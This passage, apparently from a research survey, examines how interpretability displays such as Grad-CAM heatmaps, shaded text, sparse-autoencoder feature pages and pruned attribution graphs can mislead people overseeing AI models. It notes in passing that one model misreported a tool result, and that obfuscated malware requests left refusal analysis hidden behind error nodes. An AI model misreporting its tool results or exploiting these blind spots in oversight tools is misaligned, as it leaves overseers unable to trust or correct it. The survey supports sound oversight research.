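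In *Evaluating Gradient Perception in Color-Coded Scalar Fields*, Reda and Papka (2019) asked 105 online participants which of two terrain maps was steeper on average. The smallest difference in steepness that people could judge correctly three times out of four was 2.86 percentage points with a blue-to-red diverging scale, 3.05 with jet and 3.61 with viridis. People may have used the size and number of the color patches as a clue, since steep terrain appears as many small ones.

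Color bands reduce accuracy when readers have to average over them. Quinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which climate scientists compared the average values of maps and made larger errors with the jet color scale than with scales that lighten steadily. Padilla and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when values were deliberately grouped into wide classes.

The artery study only partly fits this pattern. Many of the regions were small, and Reda's results suggest that a rainbow makes small features harder to notice. But the students were looking for a range of values, and a color band matching that range could have helped them. The diverging scale's main color change was close to the medical limit, while a rainbow changes color wherever its hues happen to meet. A color boundary can therefore help readers if it falls at a value that matters, but can mislead them if it falls elsewhere.

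### The jet overlay in Grad-CAM figures

Grad-CAM figures commonly show a jet heatmap over a photograph, with a red patch on the part that scored highest. The patch often seems to have a definite edge, so a reader may conclude that the model relied on what is inside it and ignored the rest. Both the color scale and the enlargement of the map can produce this edge.

A Grad-CAM map starts with only as many cells as the network layer it comes from, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Most programs enlarge it with bilinear interpolation, according to *Winsor-CAM*, which fills the space between cells with intermediate values. Repeating each cell's value instead gives a blocky picture that may be harder to interpret.

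Suppose the twelve patches are the cells of such a map, and the patch that scores 40 is next to the one that scores 12. Before enlargement, the top patch is dark red in jet and the other eleven are shades of blue. Enlargement fills the space between patches with interpolated scores. Halfway between the centers of these two, the score is 26, which is at 0.65 on the color scale and appears yellow, a color that none of the original patches had.

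The finished picture would show a red center surrounded by rings of orange, yellow and green. The rings would be based on only the original twelve scores, though they would look like a detailed contour map. On a single-hue blue scale, the same interpolated scores would fade gradually, with no obvious place to draw a boundary.

No study covered here tested whether readers mistake these rings for the limits of the model's evidence. It is reasonable to infer from the experiments on color bands that they do, but those experiments used terrain and artificial data without a photograph underneath.

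Laying the colors over a photograph adds another error. *CHiQPM* (2025), which proposes an interpretable image classifier, gives the usual formula:

overlay = β × color(score / highest score) + (1 − β) × photograph

β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the heatmap's strength. At 0.5, every pixel is half score color and half photograph. Dividing by the highest score scales each map separately, which has the drawback described earlier.

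Jet shows a score in the middle of the scale as light green. Blending the heatmap evenly with the photograph turns that green brownish orange over a pure red area, and a reader may take this for a high score because orange lies near jet's upper end. Over a pure blue area, the same score becomes a muted blue, close to the color of a low score. Two areas with equal attribution would look very different, and neither color would appear in the legend.

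Jet also has no neutral color for zero. Its lowest color is dark blue, so the overlay tints even regions where Grad-CAM assigned no attribution. Using a grayscale copy of the photograph, as Sundararajan and colleagues did, stops the hues from mixing, but the photograph's light and dark areas still change how strong a color looks. An overseer who needs to judge the scores would do better with the heatmap beside the photograph than on top of it.

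*CHiQPM* changes the formula for maps of single features. It multiplies each map by the ratio of the feature's activation to a reference value, capped at 1, so that a weak feature gets a weaker map. On a single-hue scale, the weaker map would only look fainter, but on jet its hues would change too, and a peak at half strength would be green instead of red. A reader might then mistake a weaker result for a different kind of result.

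### Color scales tested on AI explanations

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested color scales on explanations of an image classifier. They recruited 455 people through Mechanical Turk, including 78 who reported a visual impairment, which was color blindness for 55 of them.

Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps, judged whether the AI's prediction was correct, and rated their confidence, their mental effort and how efficiently they could work. All the heatmaps a person saw came from one method: Grad-CAM, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the pixels. They appeared in three color scales: BWR, which runs from blue through white to red; Coolwarm, a softer blue-to-red scale; and Cividis, which was designed for people with color vision deficiencies.

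Participants were right 51.4 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 73 percent. People with visual impairments were about as accurate as the others but reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency. The table shows the size of these gaps, where 0 means the two groups gave similar ratings and 1 means everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one.

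| Color scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues expected Cividis to narrow the gaps, but the gaps were wider with Cividis than with BWR. The researchers conclude that color scales affect how people experience an explanation but not how well people perform.

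The conclusion about performance is weak. If people can hardly do a task with any of the displays, the task cannot show which display is best. The conclusion also requires comparing the color scales with each other, but the published tests only compare people with and without impairments within each scale.

The wider gaps for Cividis are also uncertain. The study lists the same number of people for every scale, but the larger gaps in confidence and effort with Cividis have weaker statistical support than the smaller gaps with BWR. With equal numbers, the larger gaps should have stronger support, so the Cividis and Coolwarm results probably come from fewer people. The impaired group also included people with different visual impairments, and a scale designed for color blindness may do little for someone with low vision.

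Even so, the study gives reason not to assume that a color scale designed for accessibility will make an explanation easier to use. It did not include jet, the scale usually used for Grad-CAM overlays, so it can't show whether jet is better or worse than the alternatives.

### Scoring a color scale with its data

Testing every color scale on people is slow, so researchers also score scales by calculation. Older scores considered only the scale. Duan and colleagues argue that a score should include the data, because the change a reader sees at any point depends on both:

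visible change = speed of the color scale at that score × rate at which the scores change there

They average this over the whole picture to measure a color scale's discriminative power and use the variance to measure its uniformity, so the ranking of color scales can change with the data. A scale called spectral had the second-highest discriminative power when they scored it alone, but it dropped considerably on data concentrated in a narrow range.

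Attribution scores are often concentrated in this way. Eleven of the twelve patches lie in the lowest 30 percent of the color range, so a perfectly uniform scale would use 70 percent of its color differences on the gap between 12 and 40, leaving only the bottom 30 percent to distinguish those eleven patches.

Duan and colleagues can also adjust a scale so that color varies more across ranges where readers would otherwise see little change. But if software adjusted the scale separately for each heatmap, the same color would stand for different values in different maps. The calculated scores broadly agreed with the results of Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi on two tasks, but they don't account for color names or whether the colors have a clear order, which are central to the dispute over rainbow scales.

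In *The Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth*, Bujack, Lo and colleagues (2026) score a color scale by how well a program can recover the original data from the picture. The program divides the legend into steps a person could barely tell apart, matches each pixel to the nearest step and compares the recovered values with the real ones.

In a test of all the color scales in the plotting library Matplotlib on a small terrain map, the best was gist_ncar, which passes through many vivid colors. Plain gray did poorly because its neighboring shades are so similar, and scales that use the same color for different values did worst.

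This fits the finding that people read single values well from rainbow color scales. But the program does not treat color bands as features of the data, so it cannot penalize a scale for creating false boundaries. It also needs a legend, which Captum omits by default, and colors that a photograph has not altered. Bujack and colleagues say that accurate recovery is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good picture, and they hope to add a model of human perception later. For now, a high score from the program is a poor reason to choose a color scale for heatmaps.

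### Letting readers switch scales

If different scales reveal different things, a reader could use more than one. Reda tested this in the third experiment, where 70 new participants could press a key to switch between the single-hue blue and blue-orange scales. Each set of six pictures now had only one target, either global or local.

Half the participants switched often, about 55 times on average over 32 trials, and the other half almost never did. The frequent switchers found 63.7 percent of the targets, and the others found 38.3 percent.

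The gap is large, but participants chose whether to switch, so the more careful ones may have switched more. Those who switched also took longer, averaging 23.3 seconds per trial versus 16.4. However, the two groups did about equally well on easy trials meant to check attention. The switchers were also somewhat more likely to finish on the scale that suited the target, which suggests that switching itself helped. Randomly assigning people to have the switch or not would give a firmer answer.

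A switch between colorful and single-hue scales is easy to add to a heatmap viewer, and it would let an overseer see which boundaries depend on the colors. If an edge is sharp in a colorful scale but fades in a single-hue one, the scores may not change sharply there. Reda warns that rainbow scales are hard to read for people with color vision deficiencies and suggests blue-orange as a colorful alternative. In a printed report, the developer could show the same scores in both scales side by side.

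## Highlighted text and feature pages

Most text displays shade each word instead of printing its score. A stronger color means a higher score, and readers have to judge from the color how much the word mattered. Software could report one score per word, since a sentence has far fewer words than a photograph has pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues set text aside because they thought the problems of image displays would not arise.

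### How readers judge shaded words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how well readers judge a word's importance from its shading. They recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, showed each of them 150 sentences from reviews, and told them that an AI was judging the sentiment. The words were shaded in red of varying strength. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores behind the shading were random, so they did not systematically favor long or emotional words.

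Shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. A longer word gets a larger patch of color, which may explain the rise. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, probably because participants mixed in their own opinion of what makes a review positive. One participant gave a red period only a 3 because it was unclear why a period would be important. Ratings drifted upward over the 150 sentences.

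Readers also rated the same shade of red higher when the other words in the sentence were paler. This is less clearly a mistake, because shading has no visible maximum or minimum, so comparing the words with each other is a sensible way to read it.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the test with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real scores from Integrated Gradients. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia. They showed random scores to 64 people and scores from SHAP, another attribution method, to 36.

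| Experiment | Participants | Scores | What affected ratings besides the shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues, English reviews | 50 | Random | Word length, sentence length, sentiment, rank in the sentence, point in the session |
| Schuff and colleagues, German fact checking | 25 | Random | Word length, sentence length, place in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role, point in the session |
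| Schuff and colleagues, English reviews | 60 | Integrated Gradients | Word length, word frequency, rank in the sentence |
| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia | 64 | Random | Word length, capital letters, grammatical role, neighboring words, point in the session |
| Jacovi and colleagues, Wikipedia | 36 | SHAP | Word length, capital letters, grammatical role, neighboring words, point in the session |

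Word length affected ratings in all five experiments. The other effects were less consistent, so a designer can't assume that any one of them will appear in a new setting.

Neighboring words could make a word seem more or less important. With random scores, a moderately shaded word seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and belonged to the same phrase, as "New" does in "New York". A darker neighbor from outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the neighbor on the right could have either effect, even within a phrase. A designer would therefore have trouble correcting for neighbors by adjusting the colors.

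In their third experiment, Schuff and colleagues tried two alternatives to ordinary shading. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with a bar chart. The corrected shading used the results of the first experiment to darken words that readers would probably underrate and lighten those they would probably overrate.

The bar chart removed the effect of word length because every word had the same space for its bar. It did not remove the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected a fixed top and bottom to help. The corrected shading stopped ratings from drifting over the session but replaced the old word-length effect with a different one. Most other effects remained with both displays.

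The evidence favors bars over shading for reading the scores of single words. These experiments didn't test printed numbers, so Sundararajan and colleagues could still be right about those. The participants were laypeople who rated one word at a time. An overseer has to combine many words into a judgment about the model, and combining them could average out these effects or add them up.

### What a feature page contains

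Shaded text is also the main part of a feature page, which describes a single feature of a language model. Most features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A model can have millions of features, so an overseer who finds an active one will usually look up its page instead of studying it from scratch. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search 50 million features and similar directions.

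Its pages and those in Anthropic's reports have much in common, and each part leaves something out.

| Part of the page | What a reader can see | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | The snippets of text with the strongest activations | Text that activates the feature less strongly |
| Token shading | Which words or word fragments activate the feature most | The size of the activation, unless the page prints it |
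| Histogram | How common each activation level is | What the text at each level is about |
| Examples by activation range | Text from weak, medium and strong activations | How common each range is, unless the page prints it |
| Activation density | The share of all tokens on which the feature is active | How strongly it is active on them |
| Top logits | The tokens that the feature makes most and least likely to come next | Most effects that pass through later parts of the model |
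| Written explanation | A short label | The text that doesn't fit the label |

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the examples Anthropic published in 2024, tokens with no activation are white and those with the strongest activation are orange. As with heatmaps, the colors depend on which maximum the software uses. If it scaled each snippet to its own peak, a snippet's strongest activation would look as strong as the best example on the page, even if it was weak.

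The activation density helps a reader judge what share of a feature's activations the top examples show. Neuronpedia has a page for a feature that makes the word "dashboard" more likely and is active on 0.003 percent of tokens. The page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the density refers to this text, the feature was active on about 94 tokens, so twenty examples could show about a fifth of its activations. A feature active on 1 percent of tokens would have about 31,000 activations, and twenty examples would show fewer than one in a thousand.

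The written explanation depends on the same selection. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the website produced many of its explanations by showing the top activations to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asking what the feature was about. A newer Neuronpedia method uses the 24 tokens around each peak and the top ten logits. The explanation mostly summarizes the examples, though an overseer may take the two for separate pieces of evidence.

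### Why top examples make a feature look specific

Suppose that a feature is active on 100,000 tokens. In the strongest 1 percent of these activations, 95 percent are on-topic, meaning that they fit the feature's label. In the rest, only 30 percent are. The share that is on-topic overall is:

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.3065, or about 31 percent

The twenty strongest examples on a page would all come from the top 1 percent, and about 19 would fit the label. A reader would naturally conclude that the feature almost always responds to this topic, although more than two thirds of its activations are about something else. Showing more of the strongest examples wouldn't help, because the first thousand would look just as consistent.

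The examples also depend on which text the researchers searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google. For single neurons, the model's own units, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated the neuron most.

For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. In novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each collection suggested a clear but different label for the neuron.

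Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top examples for neurons, 82 percent of those for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

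Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences internally. Each collection occupies its own region, and sentences close together have similar content. The ten sentences farthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together, so they share a theme whether or not the direction represents it. Not every pattern was an illusion, however. The researchers also found words that became steadily more common as a neuron's activation rose, in some cases in more than one collection.

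The study was small, and sparse autoencoders are designed to produce features with more consistent meanings than neurons. But the study's advice to test a label on several collections of text still applies, because feature pages don't all use the same text. The "dashboard" page uses a general collection called the Pile, while Neuronpedia used chat conversations for a similar feature of a newer model. If the two pages' examples differ, an overseer can't tell whether the features or the texts caused the difference.

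### Checks below the top

Anthropic has tested whether its feature labels hold for weaker activations. In 2023, its researchers studied a feature for Arabic script in a very small language model. Arabic script accounted for 98 percent of tokens with activations above about 5, 25 percent of tokens where the feature was barely active, and 81 percent of all tokens that activated it. Because Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training text, even the weakest activations occurred on it far more often than chance would predict.

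One of the researchers also rated text from 11 evenly spaced activation ranges, without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. Text with strong activations fit the proposed meaning better than text with weak ones.

In 2024, Anthropic repeated the check on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each feature matched the feature's label. The strongest activations of the best-known feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments.

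Anthropic considered several reasons for this. The model might use weak activations to represent uncertainty or related ideas, the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong. Depending on the reason, when an overseer sees a "deception" feature weakly active on a transcript, it could mean that the model represents deception as possible, or that the feature is responding to something the label doesn't mention.

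*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling this a Golden Gate Bridge feature, because Anthropic's ratings show that the text at a typical activation was irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates from the published graph that the label fits less than 10 percent of the activations, and compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". The estimate is rough, but readers who looked past the top examples could see the ratings.

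### Sampling examples by activation range

A page can include weaker activations by dividing activations into ranges and showing some examples from each. The designer then has to choose between equal intervals and quantiles, as mapmakers do when they group data into classes.

Anthropic's feature pages show examples from evenly spaced ranges of activation strength. Most activations are usually weak, so strong ones get far more space than their numbers warrant. If a page has ten ranges with five examples each, and 90 percent of activations fall in the lowest range, only five of the fifty examples represent that 90 percent. The suggestion in the critique is to print each range's share beside its heading, for instance "0.4% of activations". These labels would take little space and correct most of the false impression, at least for readers who notice them.

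*DECODE* (2026) instead samples five examples from each of four quantile ranges, using activations stored on Neuronpedia. For the invented feature above, about six of these twenty examples would be on-topic, close to the true share of 31 percent. But the sample would probably include nothing from the strongest 1 percent, so a reader might never learn what the feature responds to most strongly.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two, using up to ten top examples and five from each quartile. For the invented feature, about 16 of the 30 examples would be on-topic, which again makes the feature look more specific than it is. A page that shows people this mixture should therefore separate and label the two groups.

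### Labels written from top examples or from the whole range

A language model that writes labels has the same problem as a human reader, and researchers can test it on many more features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for more than 500 features. The model saw 40 snippets per feature, either the top examples, a random sample of all activations, or a sample from each quantile range.

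The researchers then had a language model use each label to recognize text that activates the feature. In the detection test, the model judged whether each snippet as a whole activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, the researchers marked some tokens, and the model judged whether the marks were in the right places. Half the snippets did not activate the feature, and the other half came equally from each tenth of its activations, from weakest to strongest.

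| Snippets used to write the label | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Sample from each range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (label from an unrelated feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences were small, partly because the labels failed in opposite ways. Labels written from top examples were short and specific, so they were better at ruling out text that did not activate the feature but missed more weak activations. Labels written from the whole range covered more of the activations but were sometimes too broad to mean much. On a third test, which compared the label's meaning with the text's, labels from top examples scored highest, at 0.70 versus 0.66 and 0.68 for the others.

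Top examples make a label too narrow but not useless, and only a test that includes weak activations will reveal this. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests labels only on activations above the median, so a label could fail on the whole weaker half without lowering its score. One of its labels, "speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers", describes much of ordinary prose but still scored 0.84 for detection.

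The scores themselves can change with the choice of examples. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from two language models several times and changed one part of the procedure at a time, with about 250 features per experiment. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which compares the stable differences between features with the total variation in scores:

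consistency = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

A consistency of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. When the researchers only redrew the examples from the same text, detection scores had a consistency of 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other. In a test where a language model predicted each token's activation, consistency was slightly below zero. Except in the fuzzing test, the top-ranked features in one draw overlapped with those in the next little or no more than would be expected by chance. Average scores changed much less.

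An overseer should therefore put little weight on the score beside a single feature's label. Switching to another text collection was also a problem, even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. This study's detection test used top-activating examples, so it doesn't show whether examples from the whole activation range would give steadier scores.

A high score may not depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests built from Neuronpedia's stored snippets for 50 features. Simple rules based on the position or number of the marks scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 0.79. In detection tests, which have no marks, one scorer's accuracy did depend on the labels, falling from 0.80 to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled them.

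Pages for image features can also show what a feature does not respond to. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares pages that show only the top images with pages that add either the images of lowest activation or copies of the top images with the feature made stronger or weaker. The reader has to predict which of two images activates the feature more, and the test uses 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and model.

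The reader in that test was GPT-5.6-Terra, and the other tests of labels also relied mainly on language models. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the text, and the ratings agreed fairly well with the fuzzing scores (a correlation of 0.69). But those ratings don't show how much a page of top examples leads a human overseer to overestimate a feature's specificity. The arithmetic shows that the page can mislead, but a cautious reader who checks the histogram may be misled less.

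### Whether weak activations matter

Anthropic argues that a feature's largest activations affect the model most, so their meaning matters most. In the very small model from 2023, a feature's effect on the next token is roughly proportional to its activation. Anthropic's researchers expected the same tendency in larger models but acknowledged that the argument was weaker there.

A comment on the critique suggests counting each activation by its strength:

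weighted share = sum of on-topic activations / sum of all activations

If the invented feature's top 1 percent were ten times as strong on average as the rest, its weighted share would be 36 percent, only a little above the plain 31 percent. The top 1 percent would have to be about 44 times as strong for the weighted share to reach 50 percent. Weighting by strength can therefore justify a label, but only if the strong activations are common enough or extremely strong. A page could print the weighted share beside the plain one so that overseers would not have to guess it.

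Some evidence suggests that weak activations matter less. Anthropic found that setting them to zero could make features more specific without making the autoencoder much worse at reproducing the model's activity. It also reported that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones, but still causes some harm. Neither result shows that weak activations are meaningless, since many small effects can add up and the model may combine weak activations of several features.

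Researchers can test a feature's label by steering, which means setting the feature to a chosen value and watching what the model does. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This supports the label for extreme activations but gives little evidence about weak ones, because the value was far above any that occurs in ordinary text.

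Examples of either kind can also be the wrong evidence for how a feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The feature's detection score was only 0.6. Across many features, those with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to describe by their effects on the output. An overseer who wants to know what a feature does should check the top logits, or preferably a steering test, before relying on the examples.

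How much the weak activations matter also depends on what the overseer plans to do. The critique points out that a label based on strong activations may be good enough for steering, but not for an alarm that stops a model whenever a "code error" feature is active. An alarm that responded to every activation of the invented feature would be wrong 69 percent of the time. If it responded only to the top 1 percent, it would be right 95 percent of the time but would catch only 950 of the 30,650 on-topic activations, about 3 percent. Anthropic's 99th-percentile rule for flagging transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview involves the same kind of trade-off, though its error rates could be very different.

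An alarm can also fail because the feature stays inactive on text that fits its label, and no set of activating examples can reveal this. Anthropic's Arabic feature was sometimes inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different feature was active instead. One test, suggested in the critique, is to search a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation each time. On Neuronpedia, an overseer can run a small version of this test by entering new text and checking whether the feature activates.

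## Pruned graphs of a model's internal steps

A feature page describes one feature on its own. An attribution graph shows how the active features affected each other, which an overseer also needs to know to find out how a model got from a prompt to an answer. The complete graph for even a short prompt is too large to read, so software removes most of it before anyone looks. A cutoff hides low scores in a saliency map in much the same way, but a pruned graph also loses the connections that ran through the removed parts.

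### From a prompt to a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these graphs. In one example, a small research model correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

A model's own neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's neuron layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing those layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that is easier to read but less accurate. Even with 10 million features, the replacement for the small research model predicted the same next token as the original on only about 50 percent of test prompts.

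To explain a single prompt, the researchers make the two models' outputs match by adding a correction for the transcoder's error at every layer and token position. They also freeze attention, which controls how much information moves from each token to later ones, at its values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely output tokens. The edge between a source node and a target node has this weight:

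edge weight = activation of the source × strength of its connection to the target

On the order of a hundred features are active at each token position, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

### How pruning works

Anthropic's procedure removes nodes first and then edges:

1. Ignore the sign of every edge weight, or set negative weights to zero. Then divide each weight by the total going into its target, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting table A.
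2. Add up the paths between every pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so A² covers paths of two edges, A³ covers paths of three, and so on.
3. Read off each node's total influence on the output tokens, giving more weight to the more probable ones.
4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they hold about 80 percent of the total.
5. Score each remaining edge by its weight in A times the influence of its target. Keep the strongest edges until they hold about 98 percent of the total.

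The sum in the second step has a short form, in which I is the identity matrix:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output token gets 75 percent of its input from feature F and 25 percent from feature G. F gets half its input from a prompt token and half from an error node, while G gets all its input from the prompt token. The influences on the output are then 0.75 for F, 0.25 for G, 0.625 for the prompt token (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) and 0.375 for the error node (0.75 × 0.5).

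These influences add up to 2 because the token's contribution is counted once at the token and again at F or G, which it passes through. An 80 percent cutoff keeps F, the token and the error node, and drops G. G has an eighth of the summed influence, but it supplies a quarter of the output's input and carries 40 percent of the token's effect. So a graph that keeps 80 percent of the influence does not necessarily explain 80 percent of the output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the percentage as a very rough reading.

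They measure what pruning costs with a completeness score. This is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones, and it gives more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. For another acronym prompt, four cutoffs gave these results:

| Node cutoff | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
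| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and the researchers estimate that it loses about 20 percent of the behavior explained. That loss seems acceptable, since nobody could read the full graph. The researchers chose the cutoffs by hand to keep important paths while making the graph a manageable size, and they call the choice "arbitrary". The same computation can appear as 27 nodes or as 236, so readers can learn little about the model from the node count unless they know the cutoff.

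The open-source library *circuit-tracer* has the same defaults, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, but its users will also see other settings. The paper that introduced the library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), gives a code example with 0.8 and 0.95, and its links to two example graphs on Neuronpedia set the pruning level to 0.6 and 0.7.

### The cutoff applied to twelve nodes

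Suppose the twelve scores from the earlier examples (40, 12, 9, 8, 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1) are the influences of twelve nodes. A cutoff of 0.6 keeps three nodes, which hold 61 percent of the total influence. A cutoff of 0.8 keeps six nodes with 81 percent, and a cutoff of 0.9 keeps eight with exactly 90 percent. The eighth and ninth nodes both have an influence of 4, so the 0.9 cutoff shows one and hides the other unless the software keeps ties together.

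The exact rule also affects which nodes the graph includes. These counts assume that the software adds nodes until their total influence reaches the cutoff. Anthropic's published pseudocode instead keeps nodes only while the total is at or below the cutoff. At 0.8, that rule stops after five nodes, with 75 percent of the influence, and keeps only one of the two nodes that have an influence of 6. The pseudocode's rule for edges keeps tied edges together.

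A cumulative cutoff still has an advantage over hiding everything below half the maximum, because it keeps more nodes when influence is spread out, so a diffuse explanation looks diffuse. If all twelve influences lay between 8 and 9, a cutoff of 0.8 would keep ten nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) shows the same effect in an image generator, using the 80 and 98 percent defaults. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for targets in the part of the model that processes the image and 493 for targets in the part that processes text. Influence was more concentrated among the image features, so a smaller fraction of them reached 80 percent.

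Comparing the sizes of two graphs can be informative if both use the same cutoff and the same kind of transcoder. The sizes do not show how strong the influences were, because the first step of pruning rescales every node's inputs to add up to 1. That step also discards each input's sign, so a node that suppressed the answer can rank as high as one that supported it.

### What a reader may wrongly infer

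None of these papers tested what readers conclude from a pruned graph. The method itself, though, gives reasons to expect at least three mistakes.

A pruned graph can leave out most of the influence behind a model's answer, so a reader may think that the model used only a few parts to produce it. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) examines how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph still had 1,182 features after a cutoff on influence. A hand-annotated version on Neuronpedia shows 21 features in five labeled groups, which trace a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Only 30 percent of the influence that runs from the prompt to the answer passes through those 21 features.

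Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much their simplified diagrams leave out. The diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a math problem. This is reasonable for a researcher illustrating one mechanism, but an auditor may not know that the omission was deliberate. Readers of the schematic for Claude Opus 4.6's misreported tool result also can't tell how much it omits.

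A feature can affect the output by being inactive, but standard graphs include only active features, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a missing feature played no part. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "can't answer" features are suppressed when the model recognizes a name, so an explanation of a made-up answer has to include why those features were inactive. Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of the millions to add.

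Freezing attention also hides causes that act through attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and to a feature for the text after it. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model did that through attention. In the graph for the "DAG" example, the word "National" had almost no influence on the output, and the researchers suspect that it acted mainly through attention. An overseer who relied on the graph would probably conclude that the word did not matter.

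The third mistake would be to treat a path in the graph as an established sequence of steps inside the model. The path belongs to the replacement model, which can produce the same output by a different route than the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid an exchange in which Copenhagen and Denmark features kept activating each other. The number of steps in a path therefore depends partly on the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds equally small and faithful circuits in a model's ordinary neurons, without any transcoder.

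Each path also comes from a single prompt. In a review by researchers from several organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Error nodes and hand-made groups

Error nodes hold everything the transcoder failed to capture. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one stops there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the replacement model reproduces the original exactly on the chosen prompt because the error nodes correct for every mistake. An exact match is therefore not evidence that the visible features explain the output.

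Error nodes sometimes hide the part of a graph an overseer most wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text like this, and a transcoder is likely to do worse on text that differs from its training data.

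If a designer left error nodes out of a graph to reduce clutter, a feature that got half its input from an error node would seem to have only understandable causes. Pruning can also remove error nodes, because Anthropic's pseudocode ranks them along with all the others. A designer could prevent this false impression by printing, beside each feature, the share of its input that comes from errors and hidden nodes.

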